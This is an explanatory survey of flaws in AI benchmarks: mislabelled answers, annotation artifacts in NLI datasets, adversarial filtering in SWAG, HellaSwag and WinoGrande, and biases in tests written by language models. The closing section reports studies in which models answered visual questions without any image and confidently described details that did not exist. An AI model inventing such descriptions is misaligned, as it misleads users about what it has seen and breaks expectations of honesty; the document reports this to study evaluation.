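Even after guessable questions are removed, those that remain can have wrong answers. VSI-Bench takes its answers from 3D scans that other researchers had labelled for a different purpose. *ReVSI* found that these labels sometimes omit objects that are clearly visible in the video, and sometimes give objects the wrong name or size. Filling in a template doesn't reveal these errors, and Yang and colleagues' reviewers did not catch them all.

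The answers also describe the whole video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames of it. If a room has four chairs and the selected frames show only three, a model that correctly counts three loses credit.

To address these problems, the *ReVSI* researchers relabelled the objects in 381 scenes by hand and wrote new questions with separate answers for different numbers of frames. They restored some counting questions whose answer is one and added questions that combine two kinds of object, such as chairs and tables. On counting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 45.3% on VSI-Bench to 60.1% on the new test, while InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, fell from 73.9% to 43.8%, which reversed their ranking. Gemini's original score was lower than the 62% a model would get by always answering "2".

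The new test changed both the questions and the answers, so these figures don't show how much of the reversal came from labelling errors and how much from shortcuts. The black videos suggest that shortcuts played a part, since InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2" to those as well. Correcting the labels required people with 3D data expertise to check objects and draw their outlines by hand, which loses much of the speed and low cost of templates.

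## Do questions written by people have the same faults, and can filtering remove them?

When people write the questions themselves instead of correcting a program's labels, they avoid the faults of templates but introduce different shortcuts, because people who write many questions for pay fall into habits. Some of the clearest evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers have since tried to filter out these shortcuts, which made tests harder but often left other clues in place.

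### Guessing the label from half of the input

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a beach", then "A person is outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The man is asleep" can't be true (contradiction), and "The man is practising for a concert" might be true (neutral).

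SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, takes its premises from photo captions. Crowdworkers read a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI used the same procedure with premises from stories, letters, phone calls and other sources. The label describes how the two sentences are related, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it.

Two groups tested this by withholding the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the corresponding figures were 53.9% and 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used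 a neural network and reached 69.0% on SNLI.

The correction for guessing gives a rough estimate of the share of hypotheses that contain a usable clue. If the classifier does no better on the rest than always guessing the most common label, that share is (0.670 − 0.343)/(1 − 0.343), or about 50%, for SNLI and about 29% for MultiNLI.

### Habits that work like templates

Both groups looked for words that predicted the labels. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". Saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any caption about an activity, so a worker can reuse it for many captions. Gururangan and colleagues found that hypotheses with "cat" also tend to be contradictions, probably because many of the captions describe dogs.

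Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, because a worker can make a true statement by replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding an adjective or a reason, which made the sentences longer. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

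Workers may have learned some of these habits from the instructions. The example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the hypotheses were "There are animals outdoors" (entailed), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradictory). The entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words that later made entailed hypotheses recognizable, and the neutral one adds a purpose.

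A worker who always turns "dog" into "animal" is applying a rule that links wording to a label, much as a template does. But nobody has written the rule down, so a designer can't find it by reading the code. People also use many such rules, each only some of the time. The five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. In VSI-Bench, by contrast, a single answer is correct for more than half of the counting questions.

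Poliak and colleagues also tested datasets in which programs produced the hypotheses. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| JOCI | Programs that infer likely facts | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SICK | Rules that alter existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
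| SPR | Templates filled from annotations | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | A program that swaps words | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | A program that replaces pronouns | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Without the premise, the network had its largest advantage on SNLI, which people wrote. But it also had a 21-point advantage on SPR, where it beat the best published result for models that had the premise. SPR contains statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which a model can judge from the meaning of the words.

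In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly accepted and 50 that it had correctly rejected. Of the accepted ones, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of the rejected ones.

Poliak and colleagues found no general rule connecting how a dataset was made to how easily its answers could be guessed. Both people and programs left clues, but of different kinds. Crowdworkers had habits of phrasing, while programs produced broken grammar or statements that could be judged from general knowledge.

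### Did models with both sentences use the clues?

Gururangan and colleagues called a test question easy if their classifier had labelled it correctly without the premise, and hard if it hadn't. They then compared three leading neural networks of the time, giving each both sentences. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Network | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
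|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Accuracy was 21 to 30 points lower on the hard questions, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks relied heavily on artifacts. But the hard questions are not a neutral sample, because they include sentences whose wording points to the wrong label, such as an entailment that contains "no", and they may be more difficult in other ways. The networks also scored about twice chance on these questions, so they must have used the premise to some extent.

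Gururangan and colleagues warned designers not to rely on deleting easy questions. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in entailments and neutral sentences, so it becomes a clue for those labels instead. Deletion also removes legitimate questions, since knowing that a dog is an animal is part of understanding language. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance the clues across the labels.

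### Replacing wrong answers that look wrong

Adversarial filtering tries to deal with clues that nobody has identified, by letting a model find them. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, used it to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the correct ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". For most questions, the correct ending comes from the next caption of the real video. A language model wrote 1,023 possible wrong endings for each question, and the filter chose among them in a loop:

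1. Randomly assign 80% of the questions to training and 20% to testing.
2. Train a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second group, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and replace up to two per question with endings it rates higher.
4. Start again with a new random split, and continue until the classifier stops getting worse.

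The classifier combined four small models that used stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near the 25% chance level. Crowdworkers then removed endings that were gibberish or too plausible. The best model in the paper scored 59.2% on the finished test, while people scored 88%.

A model that saw only the endings still got 43.6% right, and Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain". BERT, a language model that Google released soon afterwards, scored 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT on altered versions of SWAG. Without the beginning of the story, it scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had achieved with the full question. BERT had therefore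 mostly learned to recognise the style of the program that wrote the wrong endings.

The filter could not prevent this, because it could only choose from endings the program had written. When Zellers and colleagues ran the loop again with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. Even after repeated replacements, the new endings usually still looked machine-written.

### A better writer and a stronger filter

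HellaSwag, the replacement, has 70,000 questions based on video captions and passages from WikiHow, a how-to website. OpenAI's first GPT model generated the wrong endings, and BERT filtered them. On the finished test, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%.

A filter that keeps whatever a model gets wrong will also keep questions with more than one good answer, so human checking was essential. After filtering alone, BERT scored 25.5% on the video questions, but people scored only 60%. Some of the endings that fooled BERT were reasonable continuations of the story. Crowdworkers marked these and the researchers replaced them, which raised human accuracy to 94% but made the questions easier for BERT too.

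Zellers and colleagues estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag by enlarging the models of 2019 would take about 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor, unless methods improved. They expected models to solve the dataset eventually, perhaps through new shortcuts. They planned to build another version whenever that happened, using the newest models to write and filter the endings.

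In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) later tested ten newer models on HellaSwag questions with the beginning of the story removed. In one setup, Qwen2.5-32B chose the correct ending 92% of the time with the beginning and 70% without it. Across the models tested, about 68% of answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the beginning or replaced it with meaningless Latin filler.

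They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set for faults. It agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. It found completely implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of questions, such as advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Wrong endings had grammar or spelling errors in 68.6% of questions, but only 24.1% of correct endings did, so models could often find the right answer by choosing the best-written one. As with SugarCrepe's captions, people had written the correct endings and a machine had written most of the wrong ones.

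### Cleaning up HellaSwag

Removing visible errors from HellaSwag did not stop a model from learning to pick correct endings without seeing the rest of the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested GoldenSwag, a subset that Chizhov and colleagues had selected to reduce HellaSwag's faults. Models asked to choose from the endings alone did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise correct endings this way, it scored 87% on held-out questions from HellaSwag and 93% on those from GoldenSwag.

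The two results are compatible, because training can reveal patterns that an untrained model misses, as Brown and colleagues found with VSI-Bench.

The cleaning may even have made the remaining pattern easier to learn. Some of HellaSwag's real endings are badly written, and a classifier that looks for good writing gets those questions wrong, so removing them would raise the classifier's score. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their result shows that a subset can look cleaner to a reader and still be easier to guess, but it doesn't show that models use the pattern when they see the whole question.

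### Deleting questions instead of replacing answers

A designer can also have people write all the questions and then delete those that a model answers too easily. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) did this in *WinoGrande* with puzzles modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical puzzle says that the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because "it" is too large, and asks what "it" refers to. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Experts wrote the challenge's original 273 puzzles, but Sakaguchi and colleagues cite a study that found word associations hinting at the answer in 13.5% of them.

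For WinoGrande, crowdworkers wrote 77,000 sentences in such pairs, each pair including a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article so that the topics would vary. Other workers checked them, which left 53,000. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and had it convert the other 47,000 into lists of numbers. Their filtering method, AFLite, then repeated three steps:

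1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions, to predict the answer from the numbers.
2. Score each question by how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it got it right.
3. Delete up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, but only those with scores of at least 75%.

The process ended when fewer than 500 questions qualified for deletion. It left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the original set. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. Given only the words around the blank, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, the chance level.

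In one of the deleted puzzles, a monkey loved playing with some balls and ignored some blocks, and the model had to decide which he found exciting. A model can answer by connecting "loved" with "exciting", because both words are positive. Sakaguchi and colleagues regarded this as a shortcut. But knowing that a monkey plays with what excites him is close to the common sense the puzzle is supposed to test.

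In their training results, RoBERTa stayed at chance after training on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the larger set, most of which AFLite had deleted. This suggests that the deleted questions taught it something that also helped with the ones AFLite kept, which could be real common sense or a shortcut that AFLite had missed.

AFLite also often deleted only one sentence of a pair, although the pairs were meant to stop a model from guessing by topic. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the filtered questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. By then a system called UNICORN had scored 91.2% on WinoGrande, but the 2022 paper does not treat this score as evidence of much progress in common sense.

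### Is a harder test a better one?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that selecting questions a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. Selecting this way guarantees that the test is hard for that model, but not that it covers the skills it is named after, and can remove every question about a skill the model has already mastered.

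They also worried that a model could score well just by making different mistakes. Suppose that models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a designer keeps the 20 that A gets wrong. A now scores zero. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B gets about 16 of the 20 right and scores 80%, although it is no better than A. In general, B's expected score on the filtered test is

1 − P(A and B are both wrong) / P(A is wrong).

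This depends on how many mistakes B makes and how much they overlap with the other model's. For HellaSwag, the overlap seems to have been large, since BERT was the filter and still scored higher than the other models in the paper. The title of *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) expresses a similar concern.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) made the main defence of filtering in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They argued that AFLite can find clues that dataset designers don't think of and so can't remove by hand. To test this, they planted clues in 75% of the examples in an artificial dataset. AFLite removed most of those examples, and the underlying problem remained solvable.

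Le Bras and colleagues report that filtering SNLI with AFLite reduced a leading model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high. They also trained RoBERTa on the filtered data and tested it on HANS, a collection of trick questions in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". The table shows accuracy in percent on three kinds of trick.

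| Training data | Reused words | Reused word sequence | Reused phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000 pairs) | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random selection (182,000 pairs) | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite selection (182,000 pairs) | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The third of the data that AFLite kept was more useful here than the whole dataset, so the filter had evidently removed many examples that led models to learn misleading patterns. On other tests, filtering brought small gains and some losses. These results are good evidence for filtering training data but weaker evidence for filtering tests, because a model may learn more from unusual examples even if testing it on them would misrepresent its ability.

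AFLite also doesn't distinguish between the reasons a question is easy. Its classifiers use numbers that RoBERTa computes from the whole question, so a high score may come from a clue or from something RoBERTa has understood. Le Bras and colleagues note that the photos AFLite kept from ImageNet, a large image collection, were more varied than those it removed, and that the kept photos included a monarch butterfly's cocoon. This variety answers part of Bowman and Dahl's concern about diversity, but a test with many cocoons and few ordinary butterflies is a poor measure of whether a model recognises ordinary butterflies.

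A filtered test can also become too hard to separate models. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote hypotheses intended to fool a model, in three rounds against increasingly strong models. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa trained on this data scored only 42.6% and 41.5% with the hypothesis alone, which suggests that the wording gave little away, as the designers wanted. But it scored only 43.3% and 43.0% when it was also given the premise, so these rounds could hardly distinguish a model that read the premise from one that didn't.

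Bowman and Dahl preferred to improve how questions are written, though they acknowledged that it would be difficult to show convincingly that such changes make a test valid. They cite one project that paid workers a bonus for avoiding overused words, and others in which experts added questions to fill gaps in a crowdsourced test. Sugawara and colleagues do recommend filtering, but together with tasks that require a model to explain its answers.

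## Do questions written by language models contain fewer shortcuts?

Bowman and Dahl wanted better-written questions instead of heavier filtering. Using a language model removes the incentive to rush for a higher hourly wage, and a designer who notices a recurring flaw can change the instructions and have new questions within minutes. The resulting questions are mostly well formed, but they are often easier than those people write, and the wrong options often look different from the correct ones.

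### Recreating two human-written tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests that people had written about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negation. DROP tests numerical reasoning, such as counting and subtracting.

Both tests also include edited versions of their passages or questions. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, only the car survives, which changes the answer to whether he could play his guitar after the fire.

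The researchers first used the instructions given to the original crowdworkers, but few of the resulting questions were valid, meaning they met the original guidelines. They then used new prompts that broke the task into steps. For CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo had to identify what the passage negated, restate it without the negation, consider what the negation implied, and then write a question. Even so, only 37.5% of the questions in a trial of 16 were valid. For DROP, 25% of the questions produced with the first new prompt were valid.

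Filtering helped much more. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, further language model calls checked them against the rules, and the program kept the first question that passed. For example, the CondaQA filters rejected questions that merely restated the negation, and the DROP filters rejected questions that needed only one part of the passage or required outside knowledge. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 or more questions from each final version and judged 72.8% valid for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. The same DROP prompt had scored 100% on the 16 trial questions, so a small trial can overstate how well a prompt works. Listing types of reasoning in the prompt helped with DROP, but a similar list made the CondaQA questions much worse.

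Sixteen language researchers then compared generated questions with human-written ones and chose whichever better met the guidelines. They preferred the generated question in 35.5% of CondaQA pairs and the human-written one in 32.3%. For DROP, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%, and the remaining pairs were ties. There were only 63 pairs in total, and the generated questions led by just one pair on CondaQA and two on DROP, so they met the guidelines about as well as the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated questions followed the guidelines closely because they were simpler, while people sometimes added flair.

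### Valid but easier

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues took the valid generated questions, had three people answer each one, and dropped those on which no two people agreed. Five models then answered both the human-written and the generated questions. The table shows the models' accuracy on CondaQA, how often they answered a CondaQA question correctly for all four versions of its passage, and their DROP score, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. All figures are percentages.

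| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | All four versions, human | All four versions, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

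Every model scored higher on the generated questions, although Llama and Qwen did worse on complete sets of four. The rankings also changed, with GPT-4o going from last to first on CondaQA accuracy and Llama from first to last on complete sets. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even just for comparing models.

The evidence on rankings is weak because the generated CondaQA test had only 59 questions about original passages and 44 complete sets. With 59 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could reorder models that score between 76% and 84%.

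The DROP comparison has a different problem, which is that its human-written sample was unusually hard. Gill and colleagues acknowledge this but could not fully explain it. GPT-4o scored 61.7% on that sample but 83.1% on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, which is close to its 84.8% on the generated version. The generated questions may therefore be no easier than ordinary DROP questions. CondaQA is better evidence, because the models they tested on both the human-written sample and a larger set scored about the same on each.

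An easier question doesn't necessarily contain a shortcut, and Gill and colleagues did not test whether models could answer without the passage. They suggest that the generated questions may follow systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human writers. The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones. The study does show that checking questions for validity, or asking experts which they prefer, can miss a difference in difficulty.

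### Guessing from the options

To test for shortcuts directly, Chandak and colleagues repeated their HellaSwag experiment on other tests, again training Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The table gives its accuracy in percent. The last column applies the correction for guessing from the first section to roughly estimate the share of items whose options reveal the answer.

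| Test | Who wrote it | Chance level | Options only | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam writers | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mostly people, with extra distractors by GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts working with language models | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| YourBench's replica of MMLU | A language model | 25 (if four options, as in MMLU) | 61 | 48 |

Some of the clues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which parts of a eukaryotic cell are missing from bacteria. The correct option lists six parts, and the other nine list three each. Another question asks for a change in entropy. The correct option is "0", and the other nine are numbers followed by the unit "J/K".

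More generally, correct answers and distractors come about in different ways. A correct answer has to be true, so its writer may need extra words or an unusual format. A distractor only has to look plausible, and a model that produces several at once may give them all the same form. Any such difference helps a guesser. Suppose 30% of correct answers are long but only 10% of distractors are. Someone who sees a single option, equally likely to be either, and calls it correct whenever it is long will be right 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9). In general, the best possible accuracy at this task is

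½ (1 + *TV*), where *TV* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

Here *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that a correct answer and a distractor, respectively, take the form *x*. The total variation distance, *TV*, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A trained classifier gives only a lower bound on *TV*.

If distractors come from two sources, a model can also learn to recognise the source. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten by adding distractors from GPT-4 Turbo. A classifier that recognised all six additions could ignore them and guess among the original four, as on MMLU. Qwen3-4B scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, about as expected if the extra options had made guessing no harder. This is only suggestive, because MMLU-Pro also dropped many of MMLU's easier questions and added questions from elsewhere.

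The other comparisons have the same weakness. The tests differ in their questions, subjects and number of options, so we can't attribute the higher scores to machine writing alone. Qwen3-4B also did well on a test written by researchers, the revised version of TruthfulQA, where it chose correctly between two options 83% of the time. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and correct answers fixed and have people and language models each write the distractors.

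### Separating clues from sensible guesses

A model can sometimes infer the question from its options, as the soda can example in the first section showed. In their *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues separated such cases from shortcuts by having three leading models answer up to 1,000 items from each of 12 tests using only the options, and guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models' majority answer was correct and the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of items correctly from the options, but 6% of items counted as having a shortcut. Across the 12 tests, the share of items with shortcuts ranged from 4% to 23%.

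By this measure, MMLU and MMLU-Pro were equally affected, at 12% each. That seems to conflict with Chandak and colleagues' results, but the models in the audit were not trained on the options, so they could not learn what GPT-4 Turbo's distractors look like. They also guess correctly more often with four options than with ten, which inflates the MMLU figure. The percentages are approximate because the language model that judged whether the questions matched agreed with human reviewers on 82% of items, while always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%.

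The audit found that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a correct option marked as wrong rose from 10% to 22%. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and bad options may account for some of the apparent increase in difficulty.

Only two of the 12 tests in the audit contain much machine-written text. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, where an average item broke more than 40% of the audit's 19 writing rules. Experts wrote SuperGPQA with newer models, and its average item broke 18%, compared with 5% to 12% for the exam-based tests and 21% to 27% for the crowdsourced ones. Experts working with a model may therefore write better questions than crowdworkers do, but the audit doesn't include a test that a recent model wrote by itself.

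Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the faults changed how ten models ranked. Removing items with shortcuts left the order unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from third to first. Language models were not good at repairing such errors. When GPT-5.2 rewrote faulty TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the items gained a new error.

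### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose to stop showing models the options. In answer matching, a model answers the question freely, and a second model compares its reply with a reference answer. The second model only has to recognise, for example, that "half a metre" and "50 cm" mean the same thing, so it doesn't need to solve the problem.

They first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, where a program can check answers by fixed rules. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π:

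π = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*)/(1 − *Pₑ*),

where *Pₒ* is the share of answers on which two graders agree and *Pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If each grader marks half of the answers correct and they agree on 63%, π is (0.63 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.26. The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing.

| Method | Agreement with correct grading (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
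| Answer matching, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Even a very small model was an almost perfect matcher. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and correct grading, the model had picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer on its own. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, though, because the matcher grades the same reply as the program, while a multiple-choice test requires a new attempt, and a model may answer differently the second time even without options.

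On MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, good matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to free answers also changed the rankings. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, so the test could still distinguish between models of early 2025, which had seemed close to solving it. Matching cost no more than multiple choice overall, because models wrote longer replies when given options.

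Matching requires questions that have one correct answer and make sense without the options. "Which of these is a mammal?" is useless without the list. Dropping unsuitable questions removed more than half of the items and raised the share from science and mathematics, because fewer questions in law, history and psychology qualified. Matching is also a poor fit for translation or computer code, which can be right in many ways. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once.

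### Questions that give too much away

Removing the answer options doesn't remove clues in the question itself. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had 13 language models write questions about passages from 12 datasets. They told the models to include enough detail for each question to make sense without its passage. Some models included too much, and tests with very long questions tended to be easier than the human-written questions about the same passages. GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The effect was even stronger when models answered without options.

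One of Majurski and Matuszek's example questions asks why physicists can't directly observe a pion, a short-lived particle, when it passes between a proton and a neutron. The question mentions the pion's "fleeting existence", gives the formula that relates its energy to its lifetime, and adds that the total energy doesn't change. The reference answer is that the pion exists too briefly to be observed, that the formula permits this, and that the total energy is conserved. A model could produce most of this answer by rephrasing the question. Majurski and Matuszek present the question as high-quality, and it meets their standards because the answer is correct and the source text supports it.

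Length alone can't make questions easier, because the human-written questions in Gill and colleagues' study were both longer and harder. The effect depends on whether the extra words narrow down the answer. Majurski and Matuszek did not test this by shortening the same questions, so the link between length and easiness is only a correlation.

Majurski and Matuszek's other results are more favourable to generated questions. When they combined questions generated by five models, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from human-written questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between the accuracy figures was lower, at 0.74. They also checked 120 questions that another model had written from textbooks and found 111 completely correct. The high rank correlation is compatible with the results of Gill and colleagues, who compared five fairly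 similar models, because Majurski and Matuszek's models ranged from very small to large and were therefore easier to rank. A language model had also written most of the distractors for the human-written questions, so the two sets may have shared some clues.

### Do the questions favour the model that wrote them?

A generated test could also be easier for the model that wrote it, which an average score would not show. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests and take each other's, then divided each model's accuracy by the group's average. This ratio was higher on a model's own test than on human-written tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averages 60%, a model that would normally score 60% in mathematics would score about 66% on its own test.

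Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys. Suppose a model calculates 15% of 80 as 14. It puts 14 in the key, makes the same mistake when it takes the test, and gets credit, while a model that correctly answers 12 loses the point. To measure this effect, Yuan and colleagues kept human-written questions but had each model write the answer key, which raised the model's ratio in mathematics by 0.092. Rewording the questions in the model's own style raised it by only 0.021, and using questions on topics the model had chosen raised it by 0.025. Having several models check each other's answers and combining their tests reduced the advantage to nearly zero.

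In translation, a model's advantage on texts it wrote itself depends on how well it writes the language. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for all three to translate. When the texts were in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and each model also graded the translations, every model ranked itself first. The advantage was smaller with an independent grading program, and it mostly disappeared with English texts. The models' English texts were similarly varied, but in the other languages each model repeated itself in its own way. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias.

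Other studies found no general advantage for models answering questions written by a related model. *DevBench* (2026), a programming test, compared 684 candidate tasks from each of three models. After adjusting for each test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each writer's tasks, it found no significant benefit from being related to the writer. That fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation if running the code exposes wrong answers, though *DevBench* did not test this. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on a test written by GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence, because GPT models could still have done better on that test than they otherwise would have.

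Some large score differences may come from how difficult the material is rather than which model family generated it. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.951 and 0.882 at finding relevant information in material from two GPT models, but only 0.564 in material from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the only model tested, so Claude's material may have been harder for other models too.

Individual models can also show large effects even when the average effect is small. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that use online tools, models scored only 0.5 points higher on average on tasks written by a model from their own family. But GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher on such tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower. GLM-5.1, a leading model on the test, scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Its overall score of 50.3% put it clearly ahead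 of the third-placed model, but the two were level when its own family's tasks were excluded.

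## What does it prove when a model answers without the image or the question?

A model that still answers correctly with part of the input missing must be relying on what remains, on memory or on luck. It's less clear what this implies about the model when it has the full input. This uncertainty matters more now because leading models keep much of their score on visual tests when they receive no images.

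### Describing images that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual tests without the images or video frames. Three of the tests cover medicine and microscopy, and the others cover academic subjects and video. The researchers left the prompts unchanged, including instructions to answer "based on the microscopy image". On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests near the top.

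The models often didn't mention that an image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, they described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro reported 98 people in a crowd photo that didn't exist. GPT-5 identified a missing microscope slide as kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, both with supporting details. A model's description of an image is therefore poor evidence that it used one.

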